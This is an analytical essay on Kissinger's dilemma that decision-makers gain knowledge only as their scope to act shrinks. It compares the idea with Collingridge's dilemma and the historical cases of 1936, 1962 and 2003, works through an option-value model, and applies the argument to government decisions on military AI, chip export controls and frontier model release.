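# Kissinger's dilemma of knowledge and freedom to act, and government decisions on AI in national security

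## Kissinger's argument, and the AI decisions it is applied to

Kissinger's dilemma is the claim that decision-makers have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and that this freedom shrinks as their knowledge grows. Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) developed the idea as a political scientist at Harvard in the 1950s and 1960s, before he became President Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969 and later secretary of state. He was thinking about foreign policy, especially how soon to resist a hostile power. David Collingridge made a similar claim about new technologies in 1980, and governments now face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence in national security.

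Scope for action means the range of effective measures a government can still take without unacceptable harm or expense. It can shrink without anyone making a decision. For example, a government may need to fight a full war against a threat that it could have met with a small force a few years earlier. The dilemma rests on two premises, that knowledge grows as events unfold and that scope shrinks over the same period. If both hold, a leader never has plenty of both at once, and a government that waits in order to decide better loses some of its ability to act on what it learns.

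### How the argument developed

Kissinger returned to this idea many times, but he did not always blame the same thing. *The Prophet as Statesman* (1984), D. Brent Hardt's study of Kissinger's ideas and his conduct of arms control, describes a 1956 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Kissinger criticised American policymakers for habitually putting off commitments until they had all the facts. By then, a crisis had broken out or an opportunity had gone. The result was a policy "geared to dealing with emergencies" and poor at preventing them. Kissinger thought Soviet leaders did better because their theory gave them the confidence to act before they had all the facts.

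Kissinger put the matter more generally in *A World Restored* (1957), his doctoral dissertation on the European settlement after Napoleon. He wrote that nations "'know' only when it is too late to act", while statesmen have to treat their intuitions as if experience had already confirmed them. In *The Meaning of Kissinger* (2015), the historian Niall Ferguson cites another passage from the book, where Kissinger wrote that the choice between policies lies in how the facts are interpreted, and called that interpretation "essentially a moral act". Kissinger meant that an estimate of what a rival will do depends partly on what the person making it wants to protect. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), he asked leaders for "a willingness to run risks on partial knowledge".

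In a 1963 lecture, Kissinger named this dilemma the problem of conjecture, which is the need to act on an assessment that nobody can prove at the time of the decision. He argued that every statesman must at some point choose between wanting certainty and relying on his own judgment, and that one who insists on proof becomes "a prisoner of events". By then he no longer saw the problem as a particularly American fault. If it is part of every decision about an uncertain future, reform cannot remove it as it might a national habit, and a government can only handle it better or worse.

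Kissinger's 1966 essay "Domestic Structure and Foreign Policy", which he reprinted in a 1969 collection, belongs to the same group of papers. *Conception and conjecture in statecraft* (2024), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, draws on his writings from before 1969 to set out both sides of the argument. When leaders have the most room for creative action, the knowledge to base it on is slight or ambiguous. By the time that knowledge is good enough to satisfy cautious officials, leaders can usually do little with it. Kissinger still held a similar view at the end of his life. His last book, *Leadership* (2022), borrows a line of Churchill's, which Leading Blog (2022) reproduces, about great decisions arising "where the balance quivers" and the proportions are hard to see.

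### The example of Hitler in 1936

In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, a border region from which the treaties of Versailles and Locarno had barred them, and neither France nor Britain used force in response. Kissinger used 1936 as his example in a passage that Ferguson quotes alongside the 1963 lecture. If the democracies had moved against the Nazis then, he argued, "we wouldn't know today" whether Hitler was a misunderstood nationalist, a man with limited aims or a maniac. They waited, found out that he was a maniac and had to "pay for that with a few million lives".

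The first of the example's two points is about timing. In 1936 the evidence fitted all three readings of Hitler, each reading supported a different policy, and stopping him would, in Kissinger's view, have been fairly easy. A few years later only one reading still fitted the evidence, but the easier measures were no longer available.

The second difficulty is proof. Hitler's later conduct finally settled the question, but the purpose of intervening would have been to prevent that conduct. A successful intervention would therefore have kept the evidence that justified it from ever appearing. Better intelligence in 1936 could have eased the first difficulty by showing sooner which reading was right. It could not have removed the second altogether, because even a well-informed forecast of war stays unproven if the war never happens.

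Kissinger, a refugee from Nazi Germany, did not think the leaders who waited to act against Hitler were foolish or naive. He remarked in 1957 that Stanley Baldwin and Neville Chamberlain, the prime ministers behind appeasement, had "thought of themselves as tough realists", and waiting looked like the realistic course. His example assumes that the democracies held back because they did not know Hitler's aims, rather than because they were militarily weak or their publics were unwilling to fight. Historical evidence can support or refute that assumption.

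In *The Key to Henry Kissinger's Success* (2015), Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, turned the passage into a general question about what a government is willing to give up for greater certainty about an adversary's intentions and capabilities. He had Vladimir Putin and nuclear terrorism in mind. He argued that if a government leaves terrorist groups alone early on, they may grow until they can carry out large attacks. On this view, it is reasonable to ask in each case whether greater certainty is worth what the government gives up to get it.

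### Why waiting is the safer choice for a politician

Kissinger described the individual leader's dilemma in "Decision Making in a Nuclear World", an unpublished 1963 paper that Ferguson quotes at length. A leader can adopt the assessment that demands the least effort or one that demands more. A leader who takes the easier assessment may turn out to be wrong and suffer badly for it. Kissinger wrote, "If he waits, he may be lucky or he may be unlucky." A leader who makes the greater effort on the basis of a guess may prevent a great deal of grief but can never prove that the effort was necessary.

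| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader acts early** | The leader prevents a disaster that nobody can prove was coming | The country pays for nothing, and nobody can prove that either |
| **The leader waits** | The country pays heavily and learns the truth | The country pays nothing; the leader was lucky |

The two outcomes in the upper row look the same to the public, which sees the burden of acting and no disaster. Posterity, in Kissinger's phrase, "forgets how easily things might have been otherwise". Ferguson argues that voters are therefore more likely to condemn a leader for the up-front burden of acting than to give credit for a calamity that did not occur, whereas delaying may turn out well and usually meets the least resistance at home.

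He applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence in his 1968 essay *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy*. Deterrence succeeds when no attack takes place, but nobody can demonstrate why an attack did not happen. The longer peace lasts, the stronger the argument that the opponent never meant to attack and that the preparations were a waste, so a deterrence policy loses support as a result of its own success.

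Nobody can prove that early action was needless, any more than that it was needed, so a leader who acted on a false alarm can claim to have averted a disaster. Kissinger only partly acknowledged this difficulty. He conceded in 1968 that even people who believe in deterrence cannot tell whether the peace is due to "the best possible policy or only a marginally effective one". The lack of proof therefore pushes leaders towards waiting only where the public minds the visible burdens of acting more than it values unprovable successes. That condition seems to fit Britain in the 1930s, but it seems to fit less well in a country that has just had a bad fright, where voters may punish inaction.

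### Why officials make it worse

Kissinger thought large government departments made this temptation routine. In passages that Hardt assembles from *A World Restored* and *The Necessity for Choice* (1961), he argued that a successful foreign policy depends on an estimate that is partly guesswork, but that "the essence of bureaucracy is its quest for safety". Where superiors judge their staff "by mistakes avoided rather than by goals achieved", an official has good reason to ask for another study rather than stake a career on a conjecture.

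Kissinger attributes much of the damage to how questions reach the agenda. As The Strategist summarises his complaint, administrators are busy with actual cases and have no time for hypothetical ones. They take up a problem when something forces them to, such as a budget deadline, an approaching foreign visit or a dispute between agencies. They tolerate policy planning as long as it has no consequences, and a junior-level study lets everyone feel that the matter is being dealt with. But early warnings of danger nearly always concern hypothetical cases. A government that attends only to actual ones will therefore address a danger only once it has materialised, which by the second premise is when it can do least about it.

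Committees narrow the options further because their members treat agreement as the test of an idea. Bolder proposals tend to drop out before the formal discussion starts, and the committee then looks for the middle of what remains. This is a poor method for dealing with an uncertain danger. If one adviser in ten suspects the worst and is right, averaging the advisers' views will produce a policy suited to a mild version of the threat, which may be of no use against the severe one.

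In *Crisis and Confrontation*, which *Time* magazine excerpted from his 1979 memoirs, Kissinger also complained that government departments tend to "narrow the scope for presidential decision". When asked for options, he wrote, a department will put its own preference between two absurd ones, so a president who knew nothing could please everyone by always choosing the second of the three. Departments can therefore limit a president's freedom to act well before outside events do.

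He hoped, with reservations, that scholars from outside could supply the missing boldness. The National Interest's *Kissinger's Moral Example* points to his 1959 essay "The Policymaker and the Intellectual", on whether such a person does better to serve in government or to stay independent and criticise. According to The Strategist, he also foresaw that officials would call the outsiders in late, when advice could no longer change much, and that the outsiders would then have to work at the same hurried pace as the people they advised.

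### What committees are good for

Committees also stop bad conjectures, a benefit that Kissinger's critique hardly addresses. Slow collective deliberation gives other people a chance to notice when a brilliant maverick is wrong. The Strategist gives the example of Churchill, whom admirers of bold statecraft cite for his record in the 1930s. In 1915 he backed the Dardanelles campaign, an attempt to force the straits to Constantinople that ended in an Allied withdrawal.

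Kissinger's early record supports the reply. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, he urged leaders to take risks on partial knowledge and argued that a limited nuclear war might be the lesser evil if the alternatives were surrender or annihilation. One can admire his willingness to consider such a war and still want a committee to review the idea before anyone orders it. Ferguson reports that in the early 1960s Kissinger believed South Vietnam's right to self-determination was worth American lives, despite the objections of the realist scholar Hans Morgenthau. By 1966, after seeing the war for himself, Kissinger had concluded that only negotiation could end it.

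Hardt adds three objections. First, the Soviet Union also had an enormous bureaucracy, so bureaucracy cannot explain why Moscow seemed to act more boldly than Washington. Second, a leader who fits every event into a single grand conception will miss what is distinctive about each. Third, no one person can follow the details of many crises at once, which is a reason to divide the work among departments. Kissinger granted part of this last point in 1961, when he wrote that most modern problems need the interaction of several minds. In his memoirs he went further and criticised informal decision-making. He thought that in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, officials' wish to please the president and get on with colleagues had kept them from stating real choices.

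I find the objections strong against Kissinger's picture of the solitary statesman and weaker against the dilemma itself.

A committee can improve a conjecture by exposing it to people who know different things, but it cannot turn the conjecture into knowledge. At some point, further meetings stop improving the decision while the harm from delay keeps growing. The Strategist argues that the useful question is how a government can recognise that point and act on it. It adds that, as Kissinger accepted, a leader who gets too far ahead of the public will lose the consent the policy needs, however sound the conjecture.

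### The decisions on AI

Kissinger wrote about AI in his last years, and four kinds of government decision about AI involve the dilemma he described. Two terms recur in all four. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

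The first decision is which AI systems, if any, the armed forces should field, for which tasks, and under how much human control. A defence ministry can learn something from tests and exercises, but how a system behaves against an enemy who is trying to fool it may become clear only in war, after units have trained with it and commanders have come to rely on it. "Acting early" could mean fielding the system soon, as a general who fears that a rival will get ahead would want, or restricting it before the forces depend on it, as an official who fears accidents would want. Either could cite Kissinger, since his argument does not settle which course is right.

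Governments also decide whether to control exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run frontier models. A government can refuse a licence before a shipment, but has much less control over chips already in a rival's data centres. To set the right level of control, it has to guess how much computing power will matter to military strength and how soon the rival could make comparable chips at home. If it restricts exports, it faces the same problem of proof as in 1936, because nobody can observe what the rival would have built with the chips it did not get.

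A third choice is what conditions to set for releasing frontier models, such as safety tests, reports to a regulator or official approval. The timing matters most for open-weight models, because once the parameters are public, an order to the company does not affect the copies that other people hold. If a company runs a model only on its own servers, a government that discovers a danger after release can still order the company to change or withdraw it.

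The last decision is whether to agree on limits with rivals, and what to limit. The nuclear precedent offers some encouragement. According to a paper on AI and national security from the Aspen Institute (2024), the United States and the Soviet Union began talking about a technology that was advancing quickly in ways neither understood, and they still found common interests. Each would have liked a nuclear monopoly but preferred two nuclear powers to many, so they worked to stop the weapons from spreading. Each also wanted the other's government to keep tight control over any decision to launch. With AI, ignorance may be one of the dangers that rivals have reason to limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised it through secret cyberattacks.

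## The two premises, and cases where they fail

Kissinger never laid the dilemma out as a formal argument, but it fits into three lines:

1. What a government knows about the decision in front of it grows with time.
2. Its scope for action shrinks with time.
3. So at no moment does it have enough of both.

As written, line 3 does not follow from the other two. As a hurricane approaches a city, the forecast improves and the time left to evacuate shrinks, so both premises hold. But if forecasters can be confident three days before landfall and an evacuation takes two, the mayor faces no dilemma, because the city can wait for a confident forecast and still evacuate with a day to spare.

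The missing step concerns speed. Let t_K be the earliest time at which a government knows enough to justify a given measure, and t_S the latest time at which that measure would still work at an acceptable cost. The dilemma holds for that measure only if

t_K > t_S.

If t_K comes first, the government has a window between the two dates in which to act, and its problem is to notice that window. Kissinger assumed that knowledge comes too late. He may well have been right about a sudden threat from a secretive rival, but whether the assumption holds depends on the case, and evidence can count against it.

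Both dates also depend on which action the government is considering. A government needs less evidence to justify a diplomatic protest than an invasion, so it can face the dilemma over the invasion but not over the protest.

### Knowledge of what?

"Knowledge" covers things that governments learn in quite different ways. Knowledge of the technology includes what a weapon can do, how reliably it works and how many the rival has. It comes from engineers' tests and intelligence services' counts, and it usually grows, at least while the technology changes slowly enough to be studied.

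A rival's intentions are harder to learn, partly because the rival may not have settled them. A ruler may decide how far to go only after he sees how much resistance he meets, and until then even a perfect spy could not find out. Kissinger's three readings of Hitler leave out this possibility, because they treat his aims as a fact that the democracies could in principle have discovered.

A government also has to judge what its own measure would achieve, such as whether a threat would make a rival back down or a ban would slow it. It learns this mostly by trying the measure. Waiting adds little to what it knows, so a government that waits until it finds out may never act.

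### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, published his version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that a technology's social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people discover the harmful ones, the technology is part of the economy and daily life, and control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

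Collingridge called this process entrenchment. A technology becomes costly to change because people, budgets and institutions depend on it. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track, because it and other technologies have come to depend on each other. They also say that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" meant. Without knowing what counts as early or late, nobody can tell whether the dilemma holds in a given case.

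Kissinger and Collingridge agree that knowledge grows and tends to come too late, but they differ on why the scope for action shrinks. In Kissinger's version, an adversary or events reduce it. Once Hitler fortifies his frontier, a march that would have met a few battalions meets concrete defences. In Collingridge's version, the scope can shrink without anyone being hostile. Drivers, car workers and road engineers arrange their lives around the car, so a government that later wants fewer cars faces opposition from its own citizens.

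| | Kissinger | Collingridge |
|---|---|---|
| **What leaders do not know early on** | What a rival intends | What harm a technology will do |
| **What takes the scope away** | The rival's moves, and events | Entrenchment |
| **Who resists late action** | Mainly the rival | The technology's makers and users at home |
| **The advice** | Act boldly on a conjecture | Prefer decisions that are easy to correct |

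A weapons programme can prompt a rival to build a counterpart while contractors, regiments and members of parliament at home come to rely on its orders.

The two writers differ most in the last row of the table. Collingridge assumed that decision-makers would make mistakes, and asked how cheaply they could correct them rather than how they could forecast better. As Genus and Stirling explain, he called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody knows the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since a society that abandons them loses less. He wanted governments to keep several technical options available, to favour many small units over a few huge ones, and to keep monitoring a technology after everyone had adopted it. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, and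 he found them in tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He even said that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

This advice works on both dates. An easily corrected measure needs less evidence to justify it, so t_K comes earlier, and a technology that stays easy to change keeps t_S further off. (Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open its option value.)

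Keeping decisions reversible also has limits. Liebert and Schmidt warn that anyone who applied Collingridge's criteria strictly might develop no new technologies at all. Collingridge himself counted competition between states as an obstacle, because competitors concentrate on perfecting one approach and stop looking at others. In cases like Kissinger's, reversibility can also weaken deterrence. A threat often deters because the country making it would find it hard to back out. An adversary who can see that the troops will be home next month may wait for them to leave.

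### The precautionary principle

Both dilemmas are easy to confuse with the precautionary principle, which is a rule about the burden of proof. Under its best-known wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The dilemmas describe a predicament, so one can accept them and still reject the precautionary principle.

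Collingridge's remedy would allow a risky technology if society could easily stop using it, whereas a strict reading of the precautionary principle might forbid it. Kissinger agreed with the Rio Declaration that leaders should not wait for proof before acting. But the action he had in mind might be a war, which can itself do serious and irreversible damage.

The principle is also least helpful when two rivals face each other. Building a new weapon may start an arms race, but not building it may lead to defeat. Either outcome could be irreversible, so the need to guard against irreversible harm is a reason both to build the weapon and not to build it.

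### When knowledge stays flat or falls

A rival can hide its activities so that its opponents learn very little by waiting. In April 1933, three months after Hitler became chancellor, Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, warned London that German factories could resume making war material with much less fear of detection. The regime had closed the left-wing press and punished informers. If Rumbold was right, London was losing some of its best sources just as German rearmament began to matter. He also expected the regime to repeat its "protestations of peaceful intent" from time to time to lull the outside world. His despatch opens the British Cabinet's *The German Danger* (1936), a secret collection of embassy reports.

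Knowledge can also fall behind when the technology changes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests Collingridge's dilemma against four decades of experience, describes how this happens in complex systems such as nuclear power stations. Operators learn a standard design by running it for years and seeing its minor failures. A significant innovation then changes how the parts interact, in ways that nobody can fully analyse beforehand, and part of the old experience no longer applies. If designers bring out new versions faster than operators can learn the old ones, understanding may never catch up. This is one reason to ask separately whether knowledge of AI is growing.

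Regulators can also sometimes understand a risk earlier than the dilemma assumes. According to the same article, most of the successes in environmental and safety regulation involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists understand. In the article's words, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulators could therefore work out much of the risk before the product spread.

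The same is true of some weapons. When a rival builds a missile with twice the range, a government already knows what its warhead would do to a city, but it can't infer from that whether the rival intends to fire it.

### What governments knew in 1936

In his own example, the Rhineland, Kissinger assumed that the democracies did not know what kind of leader Hitler was. The documents suggest that the British government knew a good deal. On 17 January 1936, seven weeks before German troops marched, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, circulated *The German Danger* to his colleagues with a covering note. He wrote that Hitler's policy was to destroy the peace settlement and make Germany "the dominant Power in Europe". Hitler would do this by militarising the whole nation and by expanding to absorb the Germans living in neighbouring states and gain control of raw materials. Only the "form and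 direction" of the expansion remained in doubt.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a misunderstood nationalist whom a few concessions would satisfy. Eden concluded that Britain must hurry its rearmament and should consider whether some honourable arrangement with Germany was still possible, though he did not think it would be easy.

Scholars disagree about whether ministers then ignored what they had read. *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* (Watt, 1956) describes a cabinet that met two days after the march and was inclined to take Hitler's accompanying peace offer seriously, including its 25-year non-aggression pacts, which looks like wishful thinking. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that British leaders fully understood the Nazi threat and expected a war sooner or later, but believed Germany was already ahead militarily and made concessions to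 gain time to rearm. Eden's note gives some support to both readings, since he wanted to rearm and to explore a settlement.

The French badly overestimated German strength. Their intelligence service put 265,000 men in the Rhineland, apparently because, according to Watt, it counted the members of every Nazi party organisation there. The true number, including armed police, was about 35,000. France could have raised roughly 750,000 men by partial mobilisation. Parker (1956), in *The First Capitulation*, judges that a large French attack with those forces had good prospects of success, because many German soldiers lacked training and the army had no trained reserves. He cites General Alfred Jodl, who told the Nuremberg tribunal that the French covering army alone "could have blown us to pieces". However, Jodl had a strong motive to make the German force sound weak, since he was a defendant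 arguing that it was too small to have had aggressive aims.

Nobody in Paris could know what a French march would achieve, and historians still disagree about it. Watt writes that the German troops were to withdraw if France acted. *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, a reassessment of the German generals' role written sixty years later, treats this as a legend and holds that the army never received such an order. If the troops had stood and fought, France would have faced a war instead of the fairly easy success Kissinger imagined.

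People at the time formed a view much faster. The Evening Post's *Opportunity Missed* (1936) reported from Paris that by 3 April the French ambassador in Berlin was understood to have supported the opinion that France had missed its chance. He may have been right, but he took less than a month to reach a verdict that decades of research have not put beyond dispute. Knowledge of whether a chance was missed is the kind that improves least with time.

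More accurate information might not have changed the decision. Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the French foreign minister, had expected the German move since January, and ministers had pressed the army to study a response, but on the day there was no plan. France had a caretaker government, with an election due that spring. The air force and the navy said they could not act without general mobilisation, which the cabinet seemed to agree would be economically disastrous. Newspapers of both right and left opposed action, and the British government at first urged restraint. In Watt's account, the French military appear to have written the Rhineland off as early as 1929, when work began on the Maginot Line of fortifications.

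So ignorance of Hitler's aims was at most a small part of why the democracies held back. They also had much less scope to act in 1936 than Kissinger's example requires, even though the military odds were good. France had lost some of that scope because of its own fortifications and an army that could hardly move without general mobilization. This loss was closer to the entrenchment Collingridge describes than to a result of Hitler's actions.

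### When scope grows again

Ripsman and Levy argue that Britain's leaders in 1936 expected their scope for action to grow, because rearmament would reverse the military balance by the end of the decade. They were partly right. By 1940 Britain had radar stations and modern fighters that it had lacked four years earlier. But Germany had used the same years to fortify its western frontier and take over Austria and Czechoslovakia, including the Czech arms industry. Whether waiting widens a government's scope for action therefore depends on whether it gains more from the time than its rival does.

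A crisis can also reopen choices that seemed closed. American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958, but the talks stalled, chiefly over how many inspections Moscow would allow on its territory. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing after an informal pause, and the United States soon did the same. In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the odds at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen.

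Within a year the two governments had agreed on measures they had failed to agree on before. Some of the leaders' messages during the crisis had taken many hours to arrive, and in June 1963 they signed an agreement to set up the "hotline", a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In August the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

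Little of this depended on new technical knowledge. People had proposed a direct link before the crisis, and the treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. The political part of scope had changed, that is, what each leader was willing to sign and could persuade his own side to accept.

The crisis restored only part of the scope for action. Both powers went on testing underground for decades and kept building warheads. France and China stayed outside the treaty, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere. That scope returned only because the crisis ended without a war, so a government that counts on a crisis to restore its options risks not surviving it.

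Accidents can have a similar effect while doing much less harm. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979 released so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. It still alarmed American nuclear companies enough that they set up a joint body that year to inspect one another's plants. Collingridge, who published his dilemma in 1980, regarded nuclear power as a prime example of it. The article counts nuclear power among the successes of risk management, partly because the danger is concentrated at a small number of sites run by competent organisations and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

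Sometimes control catches up without any shock. In the article's example, countries let millions of polluting cars onto their roads and only later turned to cleaner ones. Advocates of regulation often lose at first, but they tend to win later because the growing harm is harder to deny and engineers have made the remedies cheaper. Estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 after tighter controls.

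According to the article, late control is good enough only if the damage stays repairable in the meantime and there is no sudden collapse. Exhaust fumes meet that condition fairly well, but a war does not, nor does the spread of a weapon to a government that will never give it up.

### Iraq in 2003

People who want leaders to act early often cite the Rhineland, but Iraq is a counterexample they have to address. In October 2002 President George W. Bush argued that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones. He said the United States "cannot wait for the final proof", which might come in the form of a mushroom cloud. This is almost exactly Kissinger's reasoning about conjecture, and Kissinger himself had made a case for pre-emptive action against Iraq that August.

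The American-led invasion began in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. By the time American troops withdrew in 2011, the war had killed about 4,500 of them and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Before the invasion of Iraq, Washington lacked reliable knowledge of all three kinds. American analysts lost much of their information about Iraqi weapons when United Nations inspectors left in 1998, and they filled the gap by extrapolating from what they had known before. Saddam's intentions were obscure partly because he wanted Iran to believe that he might still have such weapons. The planners did not foresee the years of insurgency and civil war, so their expectations of what an invasion would achieve proved at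 least as wrong as the claims about weapons.

The case is also an exception to the rule that nobody can prove early action was unnecessary. An occupying army can inspect factories, read files and question scientists, and the invasion produced the evidence that refuted its main justification. Early action leaves the truth about a danger hidden when it deters or diverts a rival, but much less so when the actor occupies the rival's country.

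There was arguably no dilemma over Iraq in March 2003. Inspectors had returned the previous November and carried out more than 700 inspections. On 7 March their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported the same day that his teams had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Knowledge was growing quickly, and Iraq, under sanctions and inspection, could not have removed the military option within a few months.

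Supporters of the war replied that Saddam had readmitted the inspectors because an army was gathering on his border, and that the army could not stay in the desert indefinitely. Support for sanctions had also been weakening for years, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he meant to revive his weapons programmes once they ended. This argument has some merit, but it supports keeping up the pressure and renewing the inspections. The deadline came largely from Washington's own deployment, and an invading government that creates its own t_S has less excuse for treating it as beyond its control.

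This considerably weakens the advice to act boldly. People remember 1936 because the suspicion about Hitler turned out to be right. A leader who adopts the rule "act early on a well-founded suspicion" will also act on false alarms, and so has to judge the rule by its results in all the cases where it applies.

Acting early and acting on a large scale are separate choices, and time pressure is a reason only for acting early. Sending inspectors back with an army behind them was early action on a conjecture. It could be worthwhile even if the conjecture was false, and the government could have stopped there when evidence against the conjecture began to appear. The invasion required far more certainty because it was irreversible.

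### Knowledge and purpose

Looking back on the twentieth century in *Dr. Henry A. Kissinger Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Kissinger said that purposes had outrun knowledge in most earlier periods, whereas now "knowledge is far outrunning purposes". This seems to reverse the dilemma, in which leaders know too little when it matters, because here they have more knowledge than they know what to do with.

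The contradiction mostly disappears because Kissinger's dilemma concerns knowledge that helps someone decide, rather than facts alone. He had just said that "mastery of facts may lead to loss of understanding", and he thought that leaders' and publics' view of the world had probably changed more than it did after the printing press. A government can keep collecting facts without getting closer to a decision, because facts become useful only when it knows what it is trying to protect and what it would give up to protect it. Without a settled purpose, it cannot tell how much evidence would be enough, so it never reaches t_K.

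If so, the dilemma remains, but the remark weakens the hope that waiting will give governments the knowledge they lack. It also fits 1936 better than Kissinger's own reading does. Eden's colleagues had plenty of information about Germany but had not managed to rank their two policies, rearming and seeking a settlement. Bush's cabinet in 2003 had the older problem of pursuing a firm purpose with far too few facts to support it.

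## Comparing early action with waiting: a worked example

Comparing the dates t_K and t_S treats knowledge and scope as things a government either has or lacks. But a measure usually loses its effect gradually, and how much evidence is enough depends on how much harm would come from acting unnecessarily or waiting too long. A small two-period model can account for both.

Suppose a government suspects a threat and thinks it is real with probability p. A real threat does harm L if nobody stops it, and a false one does none. The government can take one measure, which costs c and averts a share e1 of the harm if taken now. If the government waits, it learns for certain whether the threat is real and takes the measure only if it is, but by then the measure averts a smaller share, e2. The drop from e1 to e2 is the scope for action lost by waiting.

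Each choice has an expected cost, which is its cost in the two cases weighted by their probabilities:

- Acting now costs c + pL(1 − e1). The government pays c whatever the truth is, and it also suffers the harm that the measure fails to avert if the threat is real.
- Waiting costs p[c + L(1 − e2)]. The government pays nothing if the threat is false.

Setting the first below the second and collecting the terms in p gives the rule. Acting now is better when

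p > c / (c + L(e1 − e2)).

(This takes for granted that the late measure is still worth its cost, so that e2 × L is larger than c.)

Let L = 100, c = 20 and e1 = 0.9. If the late measure averts 40 per cent of the harm, the threshold is 20/(20 + 50), or about 0.29. If it averts 80 per cent, the threshold is 20/(20 + 10), or about 0.67. A government that sees a 50 per cent chance of the threat being real should therefore act at once in the first case and wait in the second. The decision depends on how fast the measure loses its effect. If it lost none, e1 and e2 would be equal and the threshold would be 1, so the government should wait until it knows whether the threat is real.

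A government may also not know how fast the effect decays. If it thinks e2 is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, it can use the average, 0.6, which gives a threshold of 0.4.

### What waiting is worth

The same rule can be written as pL(e1 − e2) > (1 − p)c. The left side is the expected loss from delay, and the right side is what the government expects to save by learning that the threat is false before it pays. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) derives the same condition for a firm deciding when to build. The firm should commit only when waiting costs more than the value of the information it would gain.

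Take p = 0.25 and e2 = 0.4. The expected cost is 22.5 for acting now, 25 for never acting and 20 for waiting. An ordinary cost-benefit test would wrongly approve acting now, because it compares that only with never acting and leaves out waiting. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, finds the same fault in the traditional way of judging environmental policy.

The difference of 2.5 between acting now and waiting is the option value of keeping the choice open. If e2 were 0.8, the loss from waiting would be 10 and the option value would be 12.5.

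The value of information is the amount by which learning a fact before choosing lowers a decision-maker's expected cost. If a spy could establish today whether the threat is real, the government would act only if it was, with the measure at full strength, and its expected cost would fall from 22.5 to 7.5. The spy's report is therefore worth 15 today, but only 2.5 if it arrives in the second period, when the measure has lost half its effect. In these terms, Kissinger's complaint that nations know only when it is too late means that information loses most of its value before it arrives.

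Option value entered economics through work on the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty can lower the net benefit of an activity with environmental costs, so efficient policy will often restrict that activity. Fisher (1997) restates the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, using a tract of land that an owner can develop now, later or never. Because development is permanent, only an owner who waits can see next period's benefits and then choose the better use. An owner who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average overlooks this advantage of waiting and develops too readily.

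Claude Henry found the same effect independently in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). He considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest, and proved that planning on averages leads to irreversible choices too often, even for a planner who does not mind risk. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports an experiment in which the subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's result, so people seem to grasp it without the mathematics.

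Economists measure option value in two ways that are often confused. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. In the example it is 5, because a government that waited and learned nothing would do best never to act, for a loss of 25, and learning reduces that loss to 20. The measure in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook on investment is how much the right to postpone improves on the best choice available without it, which is 2.5 here. Fisher argued that the two are formally equivalent. In this model they agree when p is below about 0.22, where the government would wait even if it expected to learn nothing, and differ when p is higher. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, keeps them separate for a similar reason.

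### Irreversibility counts on both sides

In the case of the land and the ring road, acting is the irreversible step, so option value favours restraint. When waiting could cause irreversible harm, acting early keeps the choice open, and option value can favour it. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe such a case, which they call a "sin of omission". Nutrients from sewage can change a lake so thoroughly that the trout never come back, because another species has taken their place. An authority that controls the pollution now can let it resume if it later learns that the lake was in no danger, but if it waits, later controls may not help.

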